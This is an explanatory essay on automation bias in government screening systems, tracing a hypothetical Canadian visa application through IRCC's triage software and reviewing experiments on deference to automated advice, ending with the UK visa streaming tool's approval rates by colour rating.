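# Automation bias in government screening systems, and why it is hard to audit without reasons or disclosure

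## What automation bias is and how government screening works

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output too much weight against other evidence, or to rely on it in place of that evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation and have since found it in medicine and other computer-aided work. It became relevant to governments when they began using software to sort visa applications, benefit claims, travellers and detainees. Agencies usually say that a human officer makes every adverse decision. This safeguard works only if officers overrule the software when the evidence in the file contradicts it, which officers with automation bias tend not to do.

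A screening system is the software and procedure an agency uses to sort people or applications before an officer decides on them. An officer is the official who makes or signs the decision, whatever their title. A flag is any automated mark that singles out a case for different treatment, such as a risk score, a colour rating, a keyword alert or a recommendation. Many systems also triage cases, sorting them into queues or tiers that are handled by different officers, at different speeds or with different levels of scrutiny. Placement in a queue or tier also counts as a flag.

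### One application, from form to court

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the country's immigration department, has used software to sort visitor-visa applications since 2018. It started with online applications from China and India and added a model for applications from the rest of the world in January 2022, according to *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), an IRCC briefing note for the minister. A hypothetical example is a dressmaker in Accra who applies to spend three weeks with her sister in Toronto. The steps in this example are real, but they come from several IRCC programmes, and a single application would not necessarily go through all of them.

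The applicant uploads a form, bank statements, a letter about her business and a scan of an old passport with a Canadian visa from 2019. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) may add material she did not send. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), an official questionnaire about the tools that sort work-permit applications, lists medical information, border-enforcement records, material from police and investigative bodies, and information from other countries, chiefly the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Officers look all of this up in the Global Case Management System (GCMS), the department's case database.

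The software then applies its rules. Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, an immigration lawyer's summary of documents that IRCC released, describes two steps for the Chinese applications. The system first applied rules that IRCC's Beijing office had written, then rules that a statistics package had drawn from past decisions using a decision tree. A decision tree is a chain of either-or questions about the applicant, in which each path ends in a class of approvals or refusals. IRCC keeps its written rules internal to prevent fraud, according to its *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, but a few examples are public. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) mentions certain people whom Canada had approved for a visit in the past ten years, which would seem to fit the dressmaker.

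If the tool finds her application routine, it approves her eligibility, meaning that she meets the conditions of the visa. An officer still checks her admissibility (security and criminal background), makes the final decision and can overturn the tool's approval. If the tool does not find her application routine, an officer reviews all of it. The tool never refuses anyone or recommends refusal. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) found that the visitor-visa system's published impact assessment describes audit trails, change logs and a log of overrides for this stage, but repeatedly states that many of these records are not public.

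A file that needs an officer's review goes into a bin, then to an officer with suitable experience, possibly in another office. The record of why it went there may not last. In 2021, IRCC ran a pilot for spousal sponsorships in which the triage model generated reports for officers to use in deciding eligibility. Meurrens Law notes that the department purges those reports after use.

The officer now opens the file, often through Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that shows the details of many applications on one screen. IRCC maintains that Chinook contains no AI and makes no recommendations. Officers can use it to set up "risk indicators" and word flags that pick out applications of concern, and to keep working notes. Pemi Gill, a senior IRCC official, told a parliamentary committee that anything pertinent to a decision goes into GCMS, though officers "may write down something on the side" (openparliament.ca,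 *Evidence of meeting #7 for Citizenship and Immigration*). A Federal Court judge later found that the working notes were the only part of Chinook's spreadsheets that was not also in GCMS.

If the officer refuses an application, Chinook offers ready-made grounds that the officer can adapt, and GCMS stores the decision, the grounds and the letter. The letter may give little explanation. Das and colleagues quote an applicant's friend whom IRCC refused a transit visa because his finances were "insufficient to support the stated purpose of travel". He had reported C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours. Since July 29, 2025, IRCC has sent the officer's decision note with most refusals of temporary visas and permits, and since May 26, 2026, with most refusals of permanent residence. According to IRCC's *Explaining application refusals*, the department may remove parts of the note.

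The dressmaker can apply to the Federal Court for judicial review, in which a judge asks whether the decision was reasonable and the procedure fair. The court can obtain the complete reasons, but it might not obtain everything else. In *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Paul Daly discusses a 2024 case, *Mehrara*, in which the applicants wanted the Chinook working notes, risk indicators and spreadsheet in the court record. The judge held that their case did not need them, though he warned that systematically deleting such material could cause the government trouble.

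### What counts as automation bias

Automation bias can affect the dressmaker's file in two ways. Suppose she has married since 2019 and renewed her passport under a new name, so the software fails to find her earlier visa and marks her application as complex. The officer takes the mark as a warning and refuses her for weak ties to Ghana, although the old passport in the file shows that she came to Canada once before and left on time. This is a commission error, which means acting on an automated output that is wrong. In the Canadian case, the officer must also read the mark as a sign of risk, which is easy enough to do even though IRCC tells its officers that a tier carries no guidance about risk.

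Now suppose the software does find the earlier visa and approves her eligibility. The letter about her business gives the address of a shop that closed last year, according to another page of the same file. The officer who checks her criminal record could reopen the eligibility decision but does not notice the discrepancy, because nothing drew attention to it. Missing a problem because the system did not flag it is an omission error. *Automation* reports an experiment that gave people the same events with and without an automated aid, and concludes that omission errors came from having the aid rather than from ordinary carelessness.

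Only commission errors lead to refusal letters. Someone an officer wrongly approves has no reason to complain, so complaints and court cases will involve far more commission errors than omission errors, whatever the true proportions.

Following a flag is often right. The experiment in *Automation* also found that people with the aid did modestly better on the events where the aid was not in error. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) treats reliance as appropriate when trust matches the aid's actual reliability. Suppose that, from the papers alone, an officer would put the chance that the dressmaker overstays at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that the flag appears three times as often among people who overstay as among people who leave on time. The flag then triples the odds to 3 to 9, which is a 25% chance. An officer who moves to 25% has relied on the flag correctly, and one who moves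 to 60% has shown automation bias, whether or not the dressmaker overstays. The outcome of a single case therefore cannot show whether the officer was biased.

The calculation assumes that the flag gives the officer new information. If the software flagged the applicant because of her travel history, and the officer has already weighed that history, the flag justifies less than a tripling and perhaps no increase at all. This is a real problem for visa tools, which use information the department already holds. Rules derived from past files raise another problem. IRCC describes such a tool as estimating how likely an officer would be to approve a similar application. It is accurate when it agrees with earlier officers, which differs from correctly predicting who will overstay.

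Several neighbouring biases look much like automation bias from outside. Anchoring is the pull of whatever a person sees first, relevant or not, and it needs no machine: the length of stay that the dressmaker asks for could do it. Where the anchor is a piece of advice, researchers measure the pull as the weight of advice,

weight of advice = (final judgment − first judgment) / (advice − first judgment)

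so that an officer who starts at 10%, sees a score of 30% and ends at 20% has a weight of 0.5. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, note that a weight of about 0.5 would generally be rational for well-meant, independent advice, and that people on average move only about 30% of the way. Moving towards the advice is no error in itself.

For automation bias they use a stricter measure, counting only cases where a person had the right answer, saw wrong advice and switched. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. The rate of such reversals was about 7%. The measure is clean, but it requires a judgment made before the advice arrives. In the visa process, the software sorts the file before any officer judges it, so there is usually no earlier judgment to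 compare.

Confirmation bias is the selective handling of evidence to suit what one already thinks. A flag can trigger it. An officer who sees "complex" may search the bank statements for reasons to refuse, find some, and sincerely believe that the statements decided the matter. Selective adherence also depends on prior belief, but the belief affects which flags the officer follows. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* defines it as adopting algorithmic advice selectively, when it corresponds to stereotypes. An officer who believes that young single men overstay might follow a flag on a young single man but check the same flag more carefully on a retired couple. Averaged over all cases, that officer could seem no more deferential to flags than anyone else.

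*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) contrasts automation bias with algorithm aversion, in which people comply too little with algorithmic recommendations, and treats both as damaging to decisions. False alarms are a common reason people underuse these systems, according to *Trusting the Tool*. An officer who has chased fifty false fraud alerts may well ignore the fifty-first, which could be real. A large number of overrides therefore does not prove good judgment.

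### Three routes from the flag to the decision

A flag can change what happens to the dressmaker in three ways, and only one of them is automation bias in the strict sense.

An officer who sees the flag may give it too much weight. Whether officers see it varies, even within one department. For work permits, IRCC gives officers a spreadsheet that shows the triage result for each application. The department says it presents the result neutrally and trains officers not to let it influence them. In its assessment, the department names automation bias as the risk these measures address. For visitor visas, Das and colleagues report that officers do not learn the triage rules or receive the system's analysis. Another IRCC tool looks for patterns of fraud in past applications, and the department says it does not share the output directly with the officers who decide cases. It describes a two-step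 process meant to prevent officers from refusing applications simply because an automated system flagged them.

The flag may instead send the file to a different queue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officers on the routine queue refuse 5 in 100 files and officers on the complex queue refuse 30 in 100, and that part of the gap comes from stricter officers or less time per file. The dressmaker's chances then depend on the queue, even if nobody who reads her file has seen a flag or deferred to one. In the refusal figures, this would look the same as automation bias. It can also lead to actual automation bias, because an officer who works only on the complex queue knows what kind of files it receives and can come to expect problems without seeing a flag.

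The workflow may also make it easier to agree than to disagree. If an officer can accept the system's result with one click but has to write a paragraph to depart from it, some will accept results that they doubt. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when the correction took extra effort. In a visa office, Chinook's ready-made refusal grounds make any refusal quicker to write, whether or not the file was flagged, so an officer who already leans towards refusal has less reason to look again. An officer may go along with a flag to save ten minutes without having much faith in the software, but after doing this on enough files, the officer would probably check less carefully.

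The different ways a flag can influence a decision need different remedies. Hiding the flag from the officer should remove most of the influence of a visible mark. It does not change the flag's effect on the queue, and it may not help with the workflow if the option that agrees with the flag is still filled in by default. An agency that has hidden its flags can therefore truthfully say that its officers do not see them, even though the flags still change outcomes.

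### Reasons, disclosure and audit

People who worry about government screening systems tend to ask for "transparency", which can mean several things. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between opening a system's logic to public scrutiny, explaining a decision to the person it affects, and accountability, which requires someone who can answer for what was done. These aims correspond fairly well to disclosure, written reasons and audit, respectively, each of which has a different audience.

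Written reasons are the officer's recorded grounds for a decision, in the decision letter or the case notes. They go to the applicant, and to a court if she challenges a refusal. They are meant to let her see why she was refused and contest the decision. They need not mention a flag, and an officer swayed by one without noticing could not report its influence.

Disclosure is the release of information about the system, or about its use in a particular case, to the applicant, a court, an auditor or the public. These recipients often receive very different amounts. Canadian federal agencies must publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a standard questionnaire, for systems that make or support administrative decisions. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* says that a tool needs no assessment if it neither makes nor recommends a decision about a client, so the department lists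 the assessment for its study-permit triage tool as "not required". But a tool that only sorts applications can still alter the result through the queue route. Disclosure about individual cases is even scarcer. The work-permit assessment states that a refused client must receive an explanation of the system's role and output, but also that the department cannot disclose the spreadsheets in which officers see that output.

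An audit examines many cases to test whether the system and the officers who use it do what the agency says they do. The auditor needs records showing which files were flagged, who saw the flags, what the officer decided, and what happened to similar files without a flag. The findings go to the agency, and sometimes to a legislature or the public. An auditor could establish that flags raise the refusal rate among otherwise identical applications and still not know whether a flag caused the dressmaker's refusal.

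None of these can replace the others. The dressmaker could receive full reasons and never learn that software had sorted her file. The public could read every rule in the decision tree and still not know how officers behave when the tree is wrong. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that applicants whom IRCC has refused or delayed often cannot know whether automated sorting was involved in their case.

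Two officers could receive the dressmaker's application with the same mistaken mark on it. One might read everything, think hard about the old passport, and conclude on balance that her ties to Ghana are too weak. The other might glance at the mark and refuse. If both pick the same ready-made ground for refusal, their letters, notes and database entries will match, and nobody could tell from those records which officer judged the case and which followed the mark.

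## Controlled experiments on deference to automated advice

Experiments can distinguish judging a case from following the automated advice about it, because researchers choose the advice, know the right answer and can give the same case to other people without the advice. People followed most of the wrong advice in some experiments and very little of it in others. Much of the difference seems to depend on how easily people could see the evidence against the advice.

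### The flight simulator experiment

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented it as a warning about cockpit design, although the 80 participants were student volunteers, not pilots. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the experiment in detail.

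Each student flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right.

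Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events (3%), while students with the aid missed 2.44 (41%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The aid still improved the overall results. Students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. But a student who always obeyed the aid would have scored 88, so the students' own judgment added less than one correct response. On the twelve events where the aid failed, the reported averages imply that students with the aid got between five and six right, while students without it got nearly all twelve. An agency that looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the person and machine worked well together, and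 would not notice that the person had become a much weaker check on the machine.

### Why people stop checking

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this field in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They explain both automation bias and complacency (monitoring an automated system less closely than one should) largely through attention. Complacency appears when a person has several things to do at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one. People then neglect the automated task because it seems to be taking care of itself. Experts show complacency as well as beginners, and practice alone does not remove it. Visa officers also have competing manual tasks, such as reading bank statements and writing letters.

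A person who follows a wrong instruction from a computer may not have checked the gauges, or may have checked them and believed the computer anyway. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed engine 2 failing. Each student made 18 choices, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. Skitka scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, and it was −0.01 for another 69 students who made similar choices about a car with an on-board computer.

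Some of the students leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges, but as a group they had no preference for automation and mostly went with whichever source was more reliable. Because people who had both sources in front of them weighed them sensibly, Skitka concluded that the people in the simulator had failed to look at the other instruments. Later experiments that print the advice and the contrary evidence side by side therefore cannot show whether participants would have checked the evidence on their own.

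Checking also finds fewer errors per hour as a system gets more accurate. Suppose an officer needs five minutes to check a flag against the file, so 100 flags take 500 minutes. If 10 of the flags are wrong, the officer finds at most 10 errors, or one every 50 minutes. If only one is wrong, the officer finds at most one error in the same 500 minutes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera that fits this reasoning. The review found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

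A long run of correct advice builds trust, but the trust people report is a poor predictor of what they do. The students in Skitka's experiment thought the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, below the true figure of 94%, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Scepticism helped a little, as students who believed the aid gave more wrong instructions tended to make fewer errors.

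An officer who relies on a system for months or years may also lose the skill needed to catch its mistakes. The engineering psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because the operator is least prepared to take over when the system fails. In a position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply her argument to people who supervise AI agents and collect studies in which heavy users became less critical. The paper gives a reason to expect the same decline in a visa office, but it reports no measurements of visa officers.

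People may also feel that the machine shares their responsibility. In a questionnaire after their flights, Skitka's students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" had made more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for missed events and 0.66 for wrong instructions. Some students may have been excusing errors they already knew about, so it is unclear whether the feeling caused the errors. In a second experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 two-student crews. The crews made no fewer errors of either kind. People often try less hard in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Adding a second signature to each refusal might therefore reduce errors less than an agency hopes.

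The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues gave their pathology experts a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The experts switched from a right answer to a wrong one 19 times in 280 judgments, both with and without the countdown. The countdown seemed to make these errors worse, though, as their average distance from the true share of tumour cells rose from about 19 to 28 percentage points. The experts also moved further towards the AI's estimate overall when they had less time. Other researchers have found that people rely on automation less when time is short. A countdown may also differ from the pressure of a backlog, which wears people down over weeks.

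### The three Dutch studies

Most officers weigh a score or a mark against documents about a person, rather than monitor gauges. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reproduced this situation in three experiments in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. They took the idea from the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithmic score despite a good record.

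Each participant acted as a board member of a Dutch secondary school that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. Parents and other ordinary citizens sit on such boards. A table gave a personnel officer's short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted the teacher's future performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and others that consultants had, and they told everyone that the scores were 95% accurate.

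The three scores were 4, 6 and 8. The teacher who scored 4 always had a positive or mixed written evaluation, and one of the other two had the negative one. A participant who dismissed the teacher who scored 4 therefore followed the score against the written evidence.

| Study | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (February 2020) | 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
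| 2 (March 2020) | 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 3 (February 2021) | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

In every group, more than three quarters of participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. Members of the public followed the algorithm and the consultants at similar rates: in the first two studies combined, 11.1% followed the algorithm and 10.5% followed the consultants. A sample of that size could reliably detect a gap of about five percentage points, but might have missed a smaller one. The civil servants followed the algorithm less often than the consultants, a difference unlikely to arise by chance alone (p = 0.006).

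The second study also tested selective adherence. For some participants, the researchers gave the teacher with the lowest score a Moroccan surname, El Amrani, in place of a typical Dutch one. The 792 participants of Dutch descent dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan name 12.3% of the time and the teacher with the Dutch name 8.6% of the time, although the scores and evaluations followed the same pattern.

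Alon-Barkat and Busuioc treat this as evidence of selective adherence, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests, especially for algorithms. The result is significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which assumes the direction of the effect in advance. The researchers had registered that prediction, so the test is defensible, but a two-sided test gives p = 0.083. Most of the gap also came from participants who thought consultants had produced the scores, who dismissed the Moroccan-named teacher 12.9% of the time and the Dutch-named teacher 6.2% of the time. For the algorithm's scores, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. The study was too small to establish that the two gaps differ, but a one-point gap is little evidence of selective adherence to an algorithm.

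Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe an experiment in which Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public to predict whether American defendants would reoffend. Participants followed an algorithm's advice more when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. In a similar experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people hardly changed their predictions in response to an algorithm, even when they received feedback that it was highly accurate.

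The civil servants in the third study showed the opposite pattern, dismissing the Moroccan-named teacher 5.0% of the time and the Dutch-named teacher 8.3%. The survey went out weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which tax officials had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk. When the researchers asked for an example of a government algorithm, a third of the participants brought up the scandal.

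Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to both algorithms and discrimination. Part of their data supports this. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a gap that could easily be chance. But the civil servants may also have given the answers they thought they ought to give. A survey panel with links to the government had invited them, and the right answer was fairly obvious that month. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and say they cannot tell how long any lesson from the scandal would last.

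They also had to explain why their results differ so much from those in aviation and medicine. They suggest the reason is familiarity, since pilots and doctors have used reliable automation for years, while most of the Dutch participants had little experience of government algorithms. If so, deference could grow as officials get used to these systems. Skitka's written scenarios suggest another explanation. The Dutch participants saw the score and the evaluation side by side in a small table, so they could hardly overlook the contrary evidence. Evidence against a flag is easier to miss in an immigration file, where it might be on page 40 of a scanned passport.

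### Whether equal deference to people is reassuring

Some earlier studies compared people who received an algorithm's advice with people who received none, so any difference might have come from having numerical advice from any source. To isolate the algorithm's effect, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's Dutch study compared its advice with advice from human experts. Among the public, the effect seems to have been almost zero.

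When an officer refuses someone because of a wrong score, it hardly matters to that person that the officer would have followed a consultant's wrong score just as readily. The relevant measure is the flag effect, which is how much the flag changes the chance of an adverse decision in the same case. Measuring it requires a control group that decides the case without seeing the flag.

The Dutch studies had no such group, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the score. In the first study, 11.5% of the people with algorithmic scores dismissed the teacher with the lowest score, but 11.2% dismissed a teacher who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation. Some people evidently chose carelessly or for reasons of their own, and part of the 11.5% may have done the same. The true effect of the score could therefore be well below 11 percentage points.

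Even if officers defer equally to consultants and automated rules, a faulty rule can also cause far more wrong decisions. Suppose that officers follow wrong advice 10% of the time, whatever its source. A consultant who misjudges 200 files then causes 20 wrong decisions, while a rule that wrongly flags 50,000 files causes 5,000. Two consultants will often make different mistakes, so a second opinion can catch the first one's error, but a second officer who looks at the same flag gets the same wrong advice. An officer can also ask a colleague why an application seemed worrying, but she cannot question triage rules that she never sees.

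The Dutch result is more reassuring where an agency replaces a human adviser with a more accurate system. If officers defer to both equally, the number of wrong decisions should fall. But many screening systems mark files that officers used to assess without any advice, so all of the deference in those cases is new.

### Cadets and pathologists

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who, like the cadets, were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Each person looked at ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, a recommendation then appeared from what the survey described as an AI or a human analyst, and the person could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right or wrong.

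On the easier pictures, where people could check the answer for themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8.3% of the time and the public about 18.2%, after adjustment for differences between the groups. Kahn and colleagues also give lower rates of 3.9% and 9.0%, but these are shares of all the easy rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right and nobody could have made this error. The 7% rate in the pathology experiment has the same weakness. Anyone who quotes such a figure for a screening system should check whether it counts all the flags or only the wrong ones.

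Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI made the cadets more careful. The cadets did respond to useful information, changing their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it described the adviser as still in testing. The public made almost no distinction between the two. But the experiment did not assign anyone to training, and the groups differed in other ways. The cadets took the survey in 2025 and the public in 2022. In the practice rounds, the cadets got 77% of the pictures right and the public got 52%, which is close to guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but the model cannot adjust for everything that makes a person choose a military academy.

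The cadets and the public in this comparison were not significantly more likely to change their answer on the advice of an AI than on that of a human analyst. This matches the first two Dutch studies. In the wider survey of 9,000 adults from which Kahn and colleagues drew their public sample, differences between types of adviser were significant, so the smaller samples may have missed a modest effect.

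The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which they call algorithm aversion. That number is probably much too high. It is calculated from 1,592 rounds, and the 702 members of the public would have seen roughly 1,600 easy rounds with AI advice. It therefore seems to count people whose first answer was correct and who had nothing to change. The researchers accept that some people may have kept their answer because they were confident in it, not because they distrusted the AI.

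The pathology experiment shows that long professional experience does not prevent the error. More than half of the 28 experts had worked in the field for over 15 years. Experts with more experience relied on the AI somewhat less, while those who felt more confident with the AI's help relied on it more. On average, the AI improved the experts' estimates. Without a time limit, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

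Laboratories, however, often need to know only whether tumour cells make up more than 25% of a sample, because some genetic tests do not work below that level. On this question, the experts switched to the AI's answer 67 times, going from wrong to right 29 times and from right to wrong 38 times. The numbers are small, but an aid that improves estimates on average can apparently still do harm near a cut-off. Most decisions about visas and benefits involve some kind of cut-off. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of medical studies, which found that wrong computer advice raised the risk of a wrong clinical judgment by 26%.

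### What frontline officials say

In *From Satisficing to Artificing* (2021), Thea Snow instead interviewed frontline officials about the algorithmic tools they used at work. Most said they combined the tool's output with their own judgment, some ignored the tool, and few deferred to it.

Her interviews have an advantage over every experiment described so far, because these officials described real tools they used in their own jobs. Their accounts agree with the Dutch studies, in which most people overrode the score. But interviews, like written reasons, can reveal only what people notice about themselves. An officer who never opened the second bank statement does not know what was in it, and may sincerely say that she always reads the file.

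Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, some remembered seeing evidence that they would have expected but that had not been there. An officer could do the same in an interview or in the written reasons for a refusal, without intending to mislead.

### Tests of remedies

In a study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors. In the experiment with professional pilots, telling pilots they were accountable made no significant difference, but those who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Feeling responsible may make people check, or careful people may just tend to feel responsible. It probably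 also matters what people are accountable for, since an officer whose manager counts only the files closed each day is accountable for speed.

Skitka's experiment with the two-person crews also tested instructions and warnings. Some students were told that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and others were told that they had to. A third group learned about automation bias, including the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Half of all the students also saw the word "Verify" next to each of the aid's instructions.

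The word on the screen had no effect, and the order to verify produced no reliable improvement. Students who learned about the bias did better, following an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, against 3.84 for those told only that they could check. That was still 43% of the wrong instructions, and nothing in the experiment reduced the number of missed events. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The two findings are compatible if training reduces the errors without eliminating them. An agency that relies on a manual telling officers to use their own judgment is using one of the weaker remedies in Skitka's experiment.

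Another remedy is to have officers decide before they see the advice. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to agree with an AI's answer if they saw it before forming their own. The cadets and members of the public in the aircraft experiment all answered first, and most kept their answer when the AI was wrong. Without a group that saw the advice first, the experiment cannot show how much the order helped.

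Having officers decide before they see the system's result should guard against both kinds of error, because they have to read the file without knowing where the system found a problem or failed to find one. But agencies buy triage systems so that officers do not have to read every file in full, and a rule requiring it would cancel much of the saving. An agency could apply the rule to a sample of files, or only to files that the system has marked for closer scrutiny.

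Explaining why the system flagged a file can help an officer judge whether the reason is a good one, but it can also make the officer too trusting. Kahn and colleagues summarise a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people check the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

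Suppose a system flags an application and adds the explanation "recent large deposit". The officer finds the deposit on the bank statement and feels she has checked the flag, but she has confirmed only that the deposit exists. To judge whether it means anything, she needs the letter about the sale of a car, which the explanation leaves out. The pathology experts also had explanations, which were example images and marks on the cells the AI had detected, and some still abandoned correct answers. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether the explanations helped or hurt.

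### From one decision to thousands of files

The experiments used different tasks and counted errors differently, so their error rates cannot be ranked. The results do suggest how much task conditions matter.

| People | Decisions each | Where the contrary evidence was | Followed the advice anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the flight simulator | 100 | On gauges and a map, while they were steering | 65% of wrong instructions |
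| Dutch public | 1 | In the same table as the score | 11% of decisions |
| Dutch civil servants | 1 | In the same table as the score | 5% of decisions |
| Young members of the public | 10 | In the picture, which they had already judged | 18% of wrong recommendations |
| West Point cadets | 10 | In the picture, which they had already judged | 8% of wrong recommendations |
| Pathology experts | 20 | In the image, which they had judged two weeks earlier | 7% of all judgments with AI advice |

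The experiment with the highest rate had the longest and most repetitive task, and was the only one in which checking took attention away from other work. In these respects it resembles a visa office more than the others do. But it is also the oldest experiment in the table, and its participants were students pressing buttons in a task that didn't affect anyone's future. The Dutch studies are much closer to government work in subject, but each participant made a single decision about three people whose whole files fitted into a table.

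A vignette, a short invented case for people to decide, cannot reproduce the experience of reviewing hundreds of files. An officer who has found fifty flags in a row to be right has learned something about the system that a Dutch participant seeing the score for the first time could not know. Survey participants also know that someone is studying their judgment, so they may look for a catch, which was easy to find in the Dutch studies. An officer doing routine work has no particular reason to suspect that the flag on a given file is wrong.

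The Dutch participants also had no quota. They could spend another ten minutes on the teachers without falling behind on other work, while an officer who spends another ten minutes on each of 30 files adds five hours to the day. The risks of blame are different too. If an officer overrides a fraud flag and the applicant turns out to be a fraud, the officer's name is on the approval. But an officer who follows a wrong flag can say that the system raised a concern, and the applicant may never learn about the flag. A vignette could include a quota and a supervisor, but participants would know that neither could affect their careers.

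## How often officers agree with flags, and why that figure settles little

Agencies rarely run experiments on their own officers, but most can measure the agreement rate, which is the share of cases where officers decide in line with a flag. The remaining cases are overrides. Officials cite overrides as proof that officers make the decisions, while critics cite agreement as proof that the software makes them. The UK's visa "streaming tool" is a good test of both arguments because government inspectors published approval rates for each of its flags.

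### Green, Amber and Red

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, began introducing the tool in 2015. Staff entered an application, and the tool rated it Green (low risk), Amber (medium risk) or Red (high risk) before an officer decided it. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017) describes the tool as a decision tree of yes/no questions that drew on data about known immigration abuses. David Bolt was then the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who examines the ministry's work and reports to Parliament. By 2019 the tool added up scores for factors such as nationality, age, occupation and travel history, according to *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* (Bolt, 2020).

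The ministry defined Red applications partly as those that appeared more likely to end in refusal. Like Canada's rules drawn from past files, that part of the definition predicts officers' decisions rather than travellers' behaviour. When an officer refuses a Red application, the prediction is correct whether or not the traveller would have broken any rules.

The rating also affected how quickly officers were expected to work. In Croydon, managers expected an officer to decide 75 Green visit applications in a day, or 35 Amber, or 25 Red. The figures in Istanbul were 70, 35 and 30, plus 100 for a "Super Green" category that needed little or no judgment. In a seven-and-a-half-hour day, Croydon's targets allow 6 minutes for a Green file and 18 for a Red one. Even an officer who distrusted the tool would have had only a third as long to find a problem in a Green file as in a Red one.

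Istanbul's officers averaged 137 decisions a day at their peak in late 2016, which Bolt calculated as just over three minutes per decision. Managers said they had borrowed extra decision makers and that some staff may have worked longer days, so the true time was probably somewhat longer. The haste predated the tool, which Istanbul adopted at the start of August 2016. Officers there had already averaged about 90 visit decisions a day in June and July. But an officer with three minutes for a file has more reason to rely on the colour the tool assigns it.

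### What Croydon's officers decided

Croydon's officers decided 23,643 visit applications in January and February 2017. The counts here follow from the totals and percentages that Bolt published.

| Rating | Number approved | Number refused | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,066 | 494 | 96.4% |
| Amber | 2,969 | 693 | 81.1% |
| Red | 3,120 | 3,301 | 48.6% |

Officers refused under 4% of Green applications, and approved over 80% of Amber and nearly 50% of Red applications. Calculating an agreement rate from these figures requires deciding what each colour recommends, and the Home Office denied that the colours recommended anything. If Green means "approve" and Red means "refuse", officers agreed with 82% of the Green and Red ratings. With Amber included, the rate is still 82% if Amber means "approve", but 72% if it means "refuse".

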